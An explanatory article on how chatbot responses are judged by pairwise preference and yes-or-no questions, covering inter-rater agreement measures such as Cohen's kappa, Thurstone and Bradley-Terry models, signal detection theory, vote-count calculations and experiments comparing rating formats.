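# Pairwise preference questions and yes-or-no questions for rating conversational AI responses

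## The two kinds of question and how agreement between raters is measured

Chatbot developers rely on people, and increasingly on other models, to judge what their chatbots write. Much of this judging uses one of two kinds of question. A pairwise question shows a rater two responses to the same message and asks which is better, either overall or on a named quality. A yes-or-no question shows a single response and asks whether it has some property, does some particular thing, or is acceptable. The rater may be a crowdworker, a physician or other expert, an ordinary user, or a language model following written instructions. "Response" here means the chatbot's text, not the rater's answer.

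Suppose a user writes that they are going to Sydney, the capital of Australia, and asks which museums to see first. One response names three museums, with a line about each and a tip on opening hours. The other names only one museum. A rater asked "Which do you prefer?" will probably choose the longer response. For the question "Does this response correct the user's mistake?", the answer is no for both, because neither says that the capital is Canberra. The preference and the pair of noes can't be inferred from each other. If both responses had corrected the mistake, both answers would be yes, and the rater might still prefer the longer response.

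With a pairwise question, the rater has to pick a winner even when both responses are bad, unless the form also offers "tie" or "both bad". A yes-or-no question can show that both are bad, but it can't show which is better when both fall on the same side of the rater's threshold, the level of quality above which the rater says yes.

### What each format is for

Pairwise questions supply most of the data for training on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the best-known early example, describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers then trained a reward model, a second model that scores each response, so that the difference between two scores matched the log odds that a labeler would prefer one response to the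 other. They then trained InstructGPT to write responses that scored well. Public leaderboards also use pairwise questions. Visitors vote between two responses, and the site uses the votes to rank chatbots.

Yes-or-no questions suit jobs where somebody has written down in advance what a response must or must not do, such as checking whether it breaks a rule. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) used separate tasks for preferences and rules in its work on a chatbot called Sparrow. In one task, raters picked the response they preferred. In another, they tried to get Sparrow to break a stated rule, such as making no assumptions about the user, and then reported whether they had succeeded. Checklists ask many small yes-or-no questions about one response. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior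 physicians checked a model's responses against a list of criteria and marked each one met or not met. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's response are the loosest version, since users decide for themselves what they are judging. OpenAI uses both kinds of question in its small-scale tests of new models on real users, looking at thumbs and side-by-side preferences, according to its *expanding on sycophancy*.

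In a graded rating, as in a yes-or-no question, the rater judges one response alone, but scores it on a scale of more than two points, often 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The scale leaves room for degrees, as a comparison does. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) used all three formats in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. Some crowdworkers chose between two responses at every turn of a conversation. Others talked to a single chatbot, marked each of its responses as engaging, human-like or interesting (or left it unmarked), and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end.

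InstructGPT's labelers also used all three formats, and the results show why a developer might want more than one. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but those comparisons didn't show why. They also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about each response. The yes-or-no answers helped explain the preference because they showed that InstructGPT more often obeyed explicit constraints, such as a length limit, and less often made up facts. Most of the other yes-or-no labels, such as those for violent content and harmful advice, applied too rarely to show a statistically significant difference between models, and rare answers also cause problems for measures of agreement.

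### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to compute but can be misread, because raters agree on some items by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives two reasons why chance agreement varies between studies. The first is the number of answer options. Two people answering at random agree half the time when there are two options and a third of the time when there are three. The second is how unevenly the raters use the options. If 95% of items belong to one category and two raters assign labels at random in those proportions, they will agree on 90.5% of items.

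Chance-corrected agreement takes the luck out. The most common measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is found by multiplying, for each answer, the share of items to which one rater gave it by the share to which the other rater gave it, then adding up the products. The numerator is the agreement the raters reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

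Pairwise choices make the easiest example. Two raters go through a long series of pairs and agree on 73% of them. Each picks response A about half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. For two evenly used options the formula shrinks to twice the raw agreement minus one. The 73% is realistic: InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the researchers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) agreed with one another on 73% of pairs of summaries. The shortcut also holds up on real data. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who chose the more persuasive of two arguments agreed 56.0% of the time, which the shortcut turns into 0.12. The reported figure is 0.118. (That figure is Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that counts disagreements, handles any number of raters and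 tolerates missing answers. For simple categories the two nearly coincide.)

Now suppose two raters check 100 responses for a fault. Each flags five, with one response in common. The first rater alone flags four, the second alone flags four, and neither flags the other 91, so they agree on 92 out of 100. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

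The 92% is misleadingly high because 91 of the 92 agreements concern responses that neither rater flagged. With five flags each, the raters would have agreed on at least 90% of responses even if they had never flagged the same one. Artstein and Poesio show that when one answer is rare, kappa is close to the proportion of one rater's rare answers that the other rater matched, which is much more informative than raw agreement. Here that proportion is one in five.

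### A real case: 97.75% agreement and a kappa of zero

Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) encountered this while checking the benchmark in *PairPref*, which tests whether a chatbot that remembers a user's preference sets it aside when appropriate. Each item pairs a situation in which the preference should guide the response with one in which it should not. Two people independently judged 200 pairs (400 situations) on several questions and could answer "uncertain".

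One question was whether the user's request was natural and answerable in the situation. One person accepted 397 of the 400 situations and the other accepted 394. They rejected three and six situations respectively, with none in common. Raw agreement was 97.75%, chance agreement was 97.77%, and kappa was −0.010. On another question both people accepted everything, so chance agreement was 100% and kappa was undefined because its denominator was zero.

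On whether the preference applied in the situation, raw agreement was 99.25%, only a point and a half higher than for natural requests, but kappa was much higher, at 0.985. This is because the benchmark was designed so that about half of the situations called for a yes and half for a no, and the two people had to tell them apart to agree. They also judged whether each candidate response was acceptable, the only one of these questions about the chatbot responses themselves. Raw agreement was 87.72%, ten points below the figure for natural requests, and kappa was 0.728. Ranking the three questions by raw agreement would put natural requests second, although that question had the lowest kappa.

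Nearly all the requests probably were natural, and the two people may have rated them well. But with kappa near zero, their answers give no evidence that they could pick out the unnatural ones.

### Is kappa too harsh?

Some statisticians think that kappa unfairly lowers raters' scores when most items deserve the same answer. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (2024) explains that two raters may say yes to most items because they correctly recognise that most deserve a yes, but kappa attributes this agreement to chance. The formula assumes that raters guess on every item, which is not how people behave. Gwet's AC1 is an alternative with the same structure but a different estimate of chance agreement. For a yes-or-no question, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes answers, so it shrinks as one answer gets rarer.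 For the two raters with five flags each, AC1 is about 0.91, almost the same as raw agreement. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014) reports the same pattern in an extreme case where raters agreed only on the common answer. AC1 stayed very close to raw agreement, while kappa was negative.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa. They treat reliability as the ability to tell categories apart. When one category dominates, careless raters can agree often and even be right most of the time, so the test of reliability is whether raters agree on the rare answer.

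For judging chatbots this seems the better argument, at least when the purpose of the question is to find the rare answer. A developer looking for harmful responses gains little from two raters agreeing about the harmless ones. But kappa is unstable when there are only a few flags. If the two raters had shared two flags out of five instead of one, it would have risen from 0.16 to 0.37. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, recommends reporting a confidence interval with any of them. The plain counts of shared and unshared flags would help a reader as much.

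Studies of medical checklists often report macro-F1 as well. It is the average of two accuracy scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", with one rater's answers as the reference. Both scores count equally, however rare either answer is. *ClinConsensus* (2026) uses macro-F1 because it is less sensitive than raw agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. But macro-F1 does not correct for chance agreement. The raters with one shared flag get a macro-F1 of about 0.58, while random flagging at the same rate would give roughly 0.50.

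### Why raw agreement does not carry over between formats

Answers usually split evenly between the two options in pairwise questions but rarely do in yes-or-no questions, so the same raw agreement rate tends to mean different things in the two formats. In HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations for evaluating chatbots, physicians mark whether responses meet written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, a raw agreement rate of 77.5%. A second group of InstructGPT labelers, who had produced none of the training data, agreed on 77.3% of their preferences. Because the physicians answered "met" 77.0% of the time, they would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, compared with 50% for evenly split choices. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement,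 is roughly 0.36 for the physicians and 0.55 for the labelers.

| Judgement | Format | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five flags each, one shared (invented) | yes-or-no | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 |
| Evenly split choices (invented) | pairwise | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Natural request, Lu and colleagues | yes-or-no | 97.75% | 97.77% | −0.01 |
| Acceptable response, Lu and colleagues | yes-or-no | 87.72% | about 55% | 0.73 |
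| Criterion met, Borgohain and Mariathas | yes-or-no | 77.5% | about 65% | about 0.36 |
| Preference, second group of InstructGPT labelers | pairwise | 77.3% | 50% | about 0.55 |

The last two kappas are estimates from published totals, and the InstructGPT estimate assumes an even split. The comparison shows that the two raw figures should not be treated as equal, but it does not prove that preferences are easier to agree on than medical criteria, because the tasks and raters also differed.

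The number of options also affects how much agreement to expect by chance in comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers choosing among four texts agreed about 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 25%. That is a kappa of about 0.47, about the same as for 73% agreement on a choice between two. In *TaP* (2025), people who could answer A, B or "tie" agreed nearly 80% of the time, but how far that exceeds chance depends on how often they used each answer.

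Even the 50% chance agreement for ordinary pairwise choices depends on how researchers record the answers. They usually shuffle the order of the two responses, so a rater with no bias toward one side picks A about half the time. Suppose one chatbot wins 85% of its comparisons, as InstructGPT did against GPT-3, and two raters each favour it at that rate regardless of the particular pair. They will agree on 74.5% of pairs. Kappa is 0.49 if the researcher records the answers as A or B, but zero if the researcher records the name of the winning chatbot, because the agreement expected by chance is then also 74.5%. Recording names therefore gives the raters credit only for agreeing on which pairs are exceptions, and not for spotting the better chatbot.

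Agreement also depends on which items are chosen, because some disagreement comes from the material and would appear whoever did the rating. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same model, and on about 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, but those judgements were no longer independent. For yes-or-no questions, Borgohain and Mariathas similarly found that physicians rarely split over clearly good or clearly bad responses and often split over borderline ones, although part of that pattern is arithmetic, since the same marks define both quality and disagreement. They also found that physicians split in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out information that a physician could have asked for, compared with 13.2% where there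 was no uncertainty. Genuine medical ambiguity made no difference, at 13.4%.

Conventions differ on how high kappa should be. Artstein and Poesio describe a medical convention that treats values between 0.4 and 0.6 as moderate agreement, and a stricter one from content analysis that requires 0.8. The kappa of 0.46 for preferences falls below the stricter threshold, but this isn't necessarily a problem, because people with different tastes can be expected to disagree about which response they like. The same kappa on whether a response mentions Canberra would point to careless raters or a badly written question.

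### Agreement, sensitivity and validity

Agreement is whether raters give the same answer to the same item. Sensitivity is how readily a method detects a real difference between two systems with a given number of judgements. Smith and colleagues estimated it by the hours of crowdworker time needed for a difference to become statistically significant. Validity is whether the answer measures what the researcher meant to measure. Even perfect agreement does not guarantee validity, because raters may share the same mistaken idea of what to look for.

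InstructGPT's developers ran into the problem of validity early, when they asked labelers whether a response was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how someone would eventually use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions that a labeler could answer from the response itself, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

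## What a choice and a yes can show in theory

Some limits on what a rater's answer can show come from the question format, so clearer wording or more careful raters won't remove them. Researchers usually work out these limits by assuming that the rater perceives some amount of quality in each response, which the researcher never sees, and asking what each kind of answer reveals about that amount. Reducing a response to one number is crude, but it lets researchers make definite predictions about what each format misses and how many judgements it needs.

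### Comparisons depend only on the difference in quality

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the oldest of these models in 1927. Each response has a true quality, q. A rater's impression of the response is q plus some random noise, because raters differ and because the same rater may read a text more kindly on one day than another. The rater picks whichever response makes the better impression. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, independently for the two responses, the noise in the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, and

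P(B chosen over A) = Φ((qB − qA) / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. It is 0.5 at x = 0, so two equally good responses each win half the time. At x = 1 it is about 0.84.

R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry's model, from 1952, uses a slightly different curve:

P(B chosen over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(qB − qA))

Under this rule, the log odds of choosing B equal the difference in quality. InstructGPT's developers set up their reward model this way. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) writes both models as one formula, where the chance of winning depends on the difference in quality divided by the amount of noise.

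The probability of each choice depends only on the difference in quality, qB − qA. Adding 10 to the quality of every response leaves every probability the same, because (qB + 10) − (qA + 10) is still qB − qA. Comparison data therefore can't distinguish one set of scores from the same set shifted up or down, so Shah and colleagues by convention require the scores to sum to zero. A win rate of 61% fits two excellent chatbots and two terrible ones equally well. Ten thousand more votes would make the estimate of that rate more precise but wouldn't show whether either chatbot is any good.

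The models do make it possible to place responses that no rater has compared directly. Under Bradley and Terry's rule, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B two times out of three, and B beats C equally often, the odds are 2 to 1 each time, so A should beat C at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. This only works if some chain of comparisons links every item to every other. The choice of pairs also affects accuracy. Shah and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of comparisons, the total squared error in the scores grows with the square of the number of items if raters compare every pair, or compare everything with one common baseline. If raters compare only neighbours in a line, as happens when a developer tests each new version of a chatbot only against the previous one, the worst-case error grows at least as fast as the cube.

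### A yes depends on the rater's threshold

For a yes-or-no question, the matching model has the rater say yes when the impression exceeds a personal threshold, t:

P(yes to A) = Φ(qA − t)

Yes rates depend on the absolute quality of the responses. If every response gets worse by the same amount, the yes rates fall, while the win rates stay the same. But yes rates also depend on how strict the rater is. If a response is one unit better and the rater is one unit stricter, the yes rate doesn't change. A yes rate of 84% might come from a good response and an ordinary rater, or from a mediocre response and a lenient rater.

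Strictness can have a very large effect on how often someone says yes. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, simulated three observers who were equally good at seeing a faint pattern but differed in how readily they said yes. With no pattern on the screen, they said yes 2.5%, 10% and 40% of the time. Under the threshold model, they would say yes 17%, 39% and 77% of the time to a pattern that shifts the impression by one standard deviation.

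A rater's threshold for saying yes can reflect more than temperament. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives the best threshold from how common the target is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. These two factors conflict for baggage screeners and radiologists. Weapons and tumours are rare, which favours a high threshold, but missing one is disastrous, which favours a low one. Raters looking for harmful responses face much the same conflict.

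Suppose one response in ten has a fault, faulty responses seem worse than sound ones by one standard deviation, and the rater wants only to be right as often as possible. Landy's formula then puts the best threshold for reporting a fault at 0.5 + ln 9, or about 2.7 standard deviations above the average impression from a sound response. A rater who uses this threshold will catch only 4.5% of the faults but still be right about 90% of the time, nearly always by saying no. Instructions for this kind of question should therefore explain how bad it is to miss a fault, since raters who have to guess this will set different thresholds.

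### Why the threshold cancels in a comparison

Let xA and xB be the impressions that one rater forms of two responses. Measured from the rater's threshold, they are xA − t and xB − t. The rater prefers B if the second is larger than the first, but

(xB − t) − (xA − t) = xB − xA

so t drops out. A strict rater and a lenient one who form the same impressions will always choose the same response, even if one of them would have called both responses unacceptable and the other would have accepted both. Anything else that moves both impressions equally drops out as well, such as a difficult prompt that no chatbot handles well. Unfortunately the absolute level goes the same way. A form with a "both bad" option brings some of it back, because the rater needs a threshold to use that option.

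The cancellation depends on raters having no favourite side. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* describes several kinds of bias in experiments where people choose between two sounds or images presented one after the other. Shuffling the order stops a position bias from favouring one chatbot, but choices caused by the bias still move the win rate towards 50%.

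### How often a rater can be right

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily the person says yes. Its measure of how well the person can tell them apart is d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the average impressions the two things make, in standard deviations of the noise in those impressions.

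Suppose a rater can partly tell which responses contain a false statement. The rater's impressions of how false responses seem are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their average is d′ higher for responses with a false statement than for those without. In a two-way choice, the rater sees one response of each kind and picks the one that seems more false. The difference between the two impressions averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, so the rater is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). For a yes-or-no question, the rater sees one response at a time, half of them false, and calls it false if the impression is above a threshold. The best threshold is halfway between the two averages, and with it the rater is right with probability Φ(d′/2). With a d′ of 1, the rater gets 76% of the choices right but at most 69% of the yes-or-no questions. With a d′ of 2, the rater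 gets 92% of the choices right and at most 84% of the yes-or-no questions.

The rater reads two responses for each choice and only one for each yes or no. Two independent looks at the same evidence improve discrimination by a factor of √2, which is exactly the difference between the two formulas. For the same amount of reading, a choice therefore discriminates no better than a yes-or-no question with an ideally placed threshold, but it doesn't require anyone to place a threshold.

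Vision researchers have often preferred choices for this reason, even though choices give less precise estimates. They commonly want to know how strong a pattern must be before a person can see it. Lesmes and colleagues report that, for the same number of trials, yes-or-no estimates of that strength have a standard deviation only 25–50% as large as estimates from choices. People who can't see the pattern still choose correctly half the time, which leaves less room for their scores to change as the pattern gets stronger. Their method keeps the efficiency of yes-or-no trials and includes very weak patterns to estimate each person's threshold for saying yes and correct for it. A chatbot developer could do something similar by including some responses with known faults and others known to be sound, but this would not work for a question like "Is this response good?", which has no known correct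 answers.

People's answers also depart from the theory, which predicts the same d′ in both formats. In *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic Retrieval Processes Contribute to Age-Related Increases*, a study of recognition memory, younger and older adults both had a higher d′ when choosing than when answering yes or no. A larger study, *Executive function and high ambiguity perceptual discrimination contribute to individual differences*, found the same advantage, although its size seemed to depend on which task came first. Seeing two items together may help people in a way the theory doesn't account for. These were memory tests with right answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to opinions about text.

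### A worked example

Suppose raters' impressions of two chatbots average 0.6 and 1.0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and every rater has a threshold of 0. The yes rates are Φ(0.6) = 72.6% and Φ(1.0) = 84.1%. The better chatbot wins Φ(0.4/√2) = 61.1% of comparisons.

How many judgements would a researcher need to detect this difference? A common standard is 80% power at the 5% significance level, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when none exists. It takes about 156 comparisons, for which raters read 312 responses. For yes-or-no answers, the usual approximation for each chatbot is

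n = 7.85 × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pB − pA)²

where pA and pB are the yes rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The result is 196 answers per chatbot, or 392 in total. The difference in quality stays at 0.4 in every row of the table, so the comparison column never changes.

| Situation | Yes rates | Yes-or-no answers per chatbot | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages 0.6 and 1.0, threshold 0 | 72.6% and 84.1% | 196 | 156 |
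| Same, threshold 0.8 | 42.1% and 57.9% | 153 | 156 |
| Same, thresholds vary around 0, separate raters | 66.4% and 76.0% | 346 | 156 |
| Same, but each rater judges both chatbots | 66.4% and 76.0% | about 240 | 156 |
| Averages 2.0 and 2.4, threshold 0 | 97.7% and 99.2% | 1,126 | 156 |

With the threshold halfway between the chatbots, at 0.8, the two formats need almost the same amount of reading, 306 responses for yes-or-no questions and 312 for comparisons. Raters give about twice as many answers in the yes-or-no format, but they read one response for each answer instead of two. At a threshold of 0, the yes-or-no format needs more reading than comparisons because both chatbots already pass most of the time, so an improvement in quality turns fewer noes into yeses.

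If thresholds vary from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 1, and different raters judge the two chatbots, strictness adds a second source of noise. The gap between the yes rates shrinks from 11.6 to 9.6 percentage points, and the researcher needs 346 answers per chatbot. Having each rater judge one response from each chatbot reduces this to about 240, because a rater's strictness then affects both sides. The number doesn't fall all the way back to 196 because very lenient raters say yes to both responses and very strict ones say no to both, so their answers don't help to separate the chatbots.

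The last row shows what happens when chatbots improve but the question stays the same. Raters can perceive the difference as easily as before, but almost every response passes, so the researcher needs nearly six times as many answers. A harder question would help far more than extra raters. Moving the threshold to 2.2, halfway between the new averages, would bring the number of answers needed back to 153.

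Comparisons also measure large differences in quality imprecisely. When one chatbot wins 99% of the time, the votes show clearly which is better but only roughly by how much. Shah and colleagues prove that the possible error in the scores has no limit unless the researcher assumes a maximum difference in quality.

### Is comparing really less noisy than scoring?

The worked example gives both formats the same amount of noise. Shah and colleagues tested a related assumption, using numeric scores rather than yes-or-no answers. They ran seven tasks on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers per task, and randomly assigned each worker to either score items or compare them. The tasks included estimating people's ages from photographs, counting spelling mistakes and rating advertising taglines. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two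 consecutive items a worker had scored higher.

Direct comparisons produced fewer errors than separate scores in six of the seven tasks. For judging how much of a box a circle filled, the error rate was 6% for comparisons and 17% for scores. For the pitch of piano notes, it was 20% and 29%. Workers also finished the comparison version of every task in 44% to 73% of the time the scoring version took. Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare by scoring each item in their heads and subtracting, because the two methods would then produce about the same number of errors.

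The exception was the tagline task, the one most like judging a chatbot's writing, where comparing gave 44% error and scoring 42%. The task had no right answers, so "error" here means disagreement between workers. In an earlier version of the work, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), comparing did slightly better on taglines, with 29% error against 31%. Both gaps are too small to support a conclusion, and the large gains were in perceptual tasks that have little in common with judging prose.

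In the accompanying theory, the error in the estimated qualities shrinks at the same rate for both methods as judgements accumulate. Which method is better depends on how noisy a single judgement is, not on how many items or judgements there are. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend trying both on a few items with known answers before choosing. The same test would work for a yes-or-no question about a checkable fact.

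### How many comparisons real chatbots need

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied this kind of calculation to real votes. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors write their own prompts, and MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts. Lee took 34 pairs of chatbots from Arena, each with at least 200 votes for one side or the other, and 15 pairs from MT-Bench, and measured each pair's margin, the distance of its win rate from 50%. For 90% power at the 5% level, the number of votes needed is about 2.63 divided by the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. The chatbots in the worked example, with a margin of 11.1 points, would need about 212.

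| Pairs of chatbots | Arena margin | Votes needed | MT-Bench margin | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median pair | 32.1 points | 26 | 28.5 points | 32 |
| 25th percentile | 19.0 points | 73 | 18.7 points | 75 |
| 10th percentile | 8.2 points | 395 | 4.7 points | 1,175 |
| Median of pairs within 10 points of even | 7.2 points | 506 | 3.7 points | 1,878 |

The table doesn't support Lee's claim that most comparisons have small margins and need far more votes than researchers usually collect. Half of the Arena pairs needed about 26 votes or fewer, and only six of the 34 were within ten points of even, as were three of the 15 on MT-Bench. The figures for close pairs are rough because there are so few of them. The confidence interval for the 10th-percentile margin on Arena runs from 5.7 to 18.6 points, which corresponds to a range from about 810 votes down to about 76. Still, Lee's warning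 holds for close pairs, and a developer choosing between two versions of the same chatbot is more likely to face a close pair than a lopsided one. A test with 100 votes that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that the versions are equally good.

Cleverer sampling rarely helps. Lee proves that when all types of prompt are about equally informative, no way of distributing the votes does substantially better than spreading them in proportion to how common each type is. Lee suggests starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin. A pilot can show that a planned number of votes is far too small, but its estimate is imprecise. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 votes gives a win rate of 56%, so the formula gives a requirement of 731 votes. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 70%. If the true rate were 70%, 70 votes would be enough, but the interval also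 includes 50%, where no number would be enough.

Lee discards ties throughout, reasoning that a tie favours neither chatbot and that the remaining votes give the best case for detecting a difference. Ties were most common in the closest contests. The median tie rate was 11.4% across the Arena pairs and 21.1% among those within ten points of even. When Lee counted each tie as half a vote for each side as a check, the 10th-percentile margin fell from 13.3 to 10.5 points, which raised the required number of votes by about 60%.

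Part of that increase arises only because the formula treats every vote as a full win or loss. Half votes vary less, and accounting for this reduces the increase to about 27%, which is just the extra comparisons needed to replace the tied ones. Dropping ties therefore wastes only the effort spent on them when the goal is to decide which chatbot is better, so Lee's argument is sound.

The argument for dropping ties fails when the goal is to describe how much better one model is than another. If raters call 90 of 100 comparisons a tie and split the other ten six to four, the win rate without ties is 60%, although raters noticed a difference in only ten comparisons. In data from BigCodeArena, a similar site for computer code, Lee dropped ties and also "both bad" votes, which were the only votes that gave any information about absolute quality.

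### Where the theory fails

All of these models give each response one quality and each judgement the same amount of noise. The assumption of equal noise is doubtful. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* warns that in yes-or-no detection tasks, impressions often vary more when the target is present than when it is absent, which makes d′ misleading. Chatbots can also be uneven. Suppose one chatbot gives very good responses 80% of the time and dangerous ones the other 20%, while its rival's responses are always merely decent. The erratic chatbot wins 80% of comparisons, but on the question "Is this response acceptable?" it scores 80% and its rival 100%. A comparison records only which response won, so losing with a dangerous response counts the same as losing narrowly.

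Raters also want different things. A win rate of 50% can mean that nobody sees a difference, or that half of the raters firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other. The models treat this disagreement as noise, and it will look like noise unless the same raters judge several similar pairs. Yes rates are ambiguous in the same way when the question is about overall quality, but less so when it is about something specific. Two people who care differently about brevity can still agree that a response is under 100 words.

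Different priorities can even produce results that no set of scores can match. Suppose one rater cares most about accuracy, another about brevity and a third about tone. From best to worst, the first ranks three responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A then beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Bradley and Terry's rule predicts from the first two results that A will beat C 80% of the time, but A wins only a third of the time. The model fits all three results best by giving the responses the same score, which predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. A single rater can produce the same cycle by always picking whichever response is better on two of the three qualities.

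The hardest problem for the theory is that a rater may notice some things only when two responses are side by side. A rater who has forgotten that Canberra is the capital of Australia may find nothing wrong with a list of Sydney museums, but the same list looks careless beside a response that corrects the user's mistake. A model that gives each response one fixed number cannot represent a drop in quality caused by the comparison. The second response can also draw attention to something trivial, such as length. The question "Does this response correct the user's mistake?" would point the rater to the problem without a second response, but only if somebody had thought to ask it.

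## Experiments in which the same responses were both rated and compared

The studies in this section compare pairwise choices with graded ratings, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, not yes-or-no answers. They are good evidence on whether seeing one response or two matters, but only indirect evidence about yes-or-no questions. In most of them, the researchers turned a rater's two scores into a preference by checking which was higher, which removes the effect of the rater's strictness. Strictness does affect yes-or-no answers, so agreement on a question like "Is this response good?" could be worse than these results suggest.

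Many researchers expect comparing responses to produce better agreement than scoring them. The usual reason, repeated in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), is that comparing is a simpler task. There is also a case for the opposite view, since a choice can be worked out from two scores but not the other way round. Shah and colleagues showed that which method works better depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is. Only experiments can determine that for chatbot responses.

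### The same people doing both tasks

The cleanest test comes from *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), which used 720 prompts, each with two responses, from a dataset Anthropic had published for training chatbots. Thirty-three students on a graduate computer science course judged about 40 prompts each after an hour of training. In one task they scored the quality of single responses from 1 to 5. In the other they saw both responses, chose A, B or neither, and marked whether the better one was a little or much better. Every student did both tasks at different times, with the items reshuffled, and two students judged each item. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

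Students agreed with each other about equally in both formats. Weighted kappa, which counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one, was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the choices with their strengths. This comparison slightly favors scores, because students can agree that one prompt drew worse responses than another, which raises agreement on scores but not on choices. The direction of preference is a fairer test, and its kappa was 0.38 when inferred from scores and 0.40 for direct choices. Students gave the same answer more often when choosing (59% of pairs against 54%), but they also picked opposite winners more often (19% against 14%).

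Students also chose the first response more often than the second, in 43% of cases against 37%. From the choices alone, this could have been a bias towards whichever response came first. But the first responses also got more top scores from students who read one response at a time, 23% against 16%, so they were probably better.

Dsouza and Kovatchev then compared each student's choices with the same student's scores. The two matched in 60% of cases, and in 88% they either matched or one of them was a tie. Kappa was 0.50. The researchers conclude that the two tasks may measure different things.

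Changing the question format altered the answers less than changing the student did. Kappa was 0.50 between one student's answers in the two formats, compared with 0.38 or 0.40 between two students using the same format. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe agreement as lower across formats than between students, but this is true only after they remove the items on which students disagreed most, which automatically raises agreement within each format.

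The experiment also lacks a baseline for consistency, because no student did the same task twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their pairwise judgements after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. If about a fifth of Dsouza and Kovatchev's score pairs tied, as a fifth of the choices did, then students who chose a winner had also given it the higher score about two thirds of the time. Seventy-five judgements make a rough benchmark, but the inconsistency between formats could easily be the ordinary inconsistency people show when they answer the same question twice.

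The same problem affects their finding about ambiguous items, which they defined as those where two students' answers were at least three points apart. The sets of ambiguous items in the two formats had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item. But only 9.8% of scored items and 13% of compared items were ambiguous, so chance alone would produce an overlap of 0.10 to 0.15, and a single careless answer can move an item in or out of the set. Students repeating the same format might not have produced a much larger overlap.

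Pooling the two sets of labels gave four judgements per pair and barely changed agreement, with an alpha of 0.45 compared with 0.44 for the choices alone. Agreement rose on the ambiguous items and fell on the clear ones, which Dsouza and Kovatchev take as further evidence that the formats differ. However, they had sorted the items by how well the first labels agreed, so adding any new labels would have had this effect. The nearly unchanged overall alpha fits better with the two formats being noisy measures of much the same thing.

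### How often ratings and choices contradict each other

A more alarming result comes from Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, who report that ratings and choices disagree about 60% of the time. Their 500 pairs of responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 13 workers scored single responses from 1 to 7, while a different 13 chose between the two responses or marked them equal. The researchers combined three workers' answers for each item. The exact figure for people is 59.4%. (The introduction gives 58%, which is the figure for GPT-3.5, a model that did the same tasks.)

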